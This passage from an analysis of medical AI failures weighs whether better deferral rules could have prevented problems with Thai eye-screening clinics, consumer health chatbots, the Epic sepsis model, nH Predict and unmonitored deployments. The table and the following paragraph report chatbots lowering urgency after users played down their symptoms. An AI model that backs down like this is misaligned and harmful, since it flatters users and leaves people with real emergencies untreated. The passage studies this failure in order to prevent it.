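### Which failures a better deferral rule could have prevented

| Case | What went wrong | Could a better deferral rule have helped? | What else was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai eye clinics | The system treated referrals as almost free | Partly | Darker rooms and specialists' time |
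| Consumer chatbots | They backed down when users minimized symptoms | Probably a lot | A clinician or service to send people to |
| Epic sepsis model | Its score rose after doctors had acted | No | New inputs, labels and tests |
| nH Predict, as alleged | Staff had to follow the estimate | No | Authority to depart from it |
| The 12 deployments | No reported oversight after launch | No | Staff time for monitoring |

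The chatbots are the best candidates for a better rule. A developer could require that once a chatbot has identified an emergency, only new clinical information can lower the urgency. This would have prevented many of the cases in *SIM-UT* where a chatbot backed down. But it isn't always clear what counts as new clinical information. A patient who says "I'm not in any pain" is playing down the problem but also reporting a symptom. The rule would also send more people to the hospital needlessly.

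Another option is to decide early whether a user has an emergency, but only when the evidence is strong. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested models that give a probability for each level of urgency instead of free text. The best model could rule an emergency in or out for about half of users at a 5% error margin, using basic facts about the user, the main complaint, risk factors and answers about warning signs. The rest would continue with the full assessment. A service would need to know how many of the errors were missed emergencies before accepting a 5% margin.

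The early Epic scores were no better than chance before treatment, so no deferral rule could have made them useful. The best tuberculosis products in the CoDoC study had a milder form of this problem.

If the allegations about nH Predict are true, even a perfect rule for handing cases to clinicians would have changed little, because the clinicians couldn't act on what they saw. Penalizing clinicians who miss a target for agreement with the algorithm would also make automation bias worse.

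Agyei's *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) treats the Epic and Thai cases as failures to make clear who had to validate, monitor or correct the system. This explanation fits Epic better than Thailand, where the researchers watched the clinics closely and then changed the protocol. Assigning responsibility clearly also doesn't give anyone time to do the work. The legal scholar Price argues in *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that rushed clinicians have little capacity for careful oversight, especially in poorly funded settings. He wants hospitals to give them limited, clearly defined roles, with training and continued monitoring. The Thai specialist who reviewed rejected photos had such a role, with one question to answer about each patient and the authority to cancel the trip.
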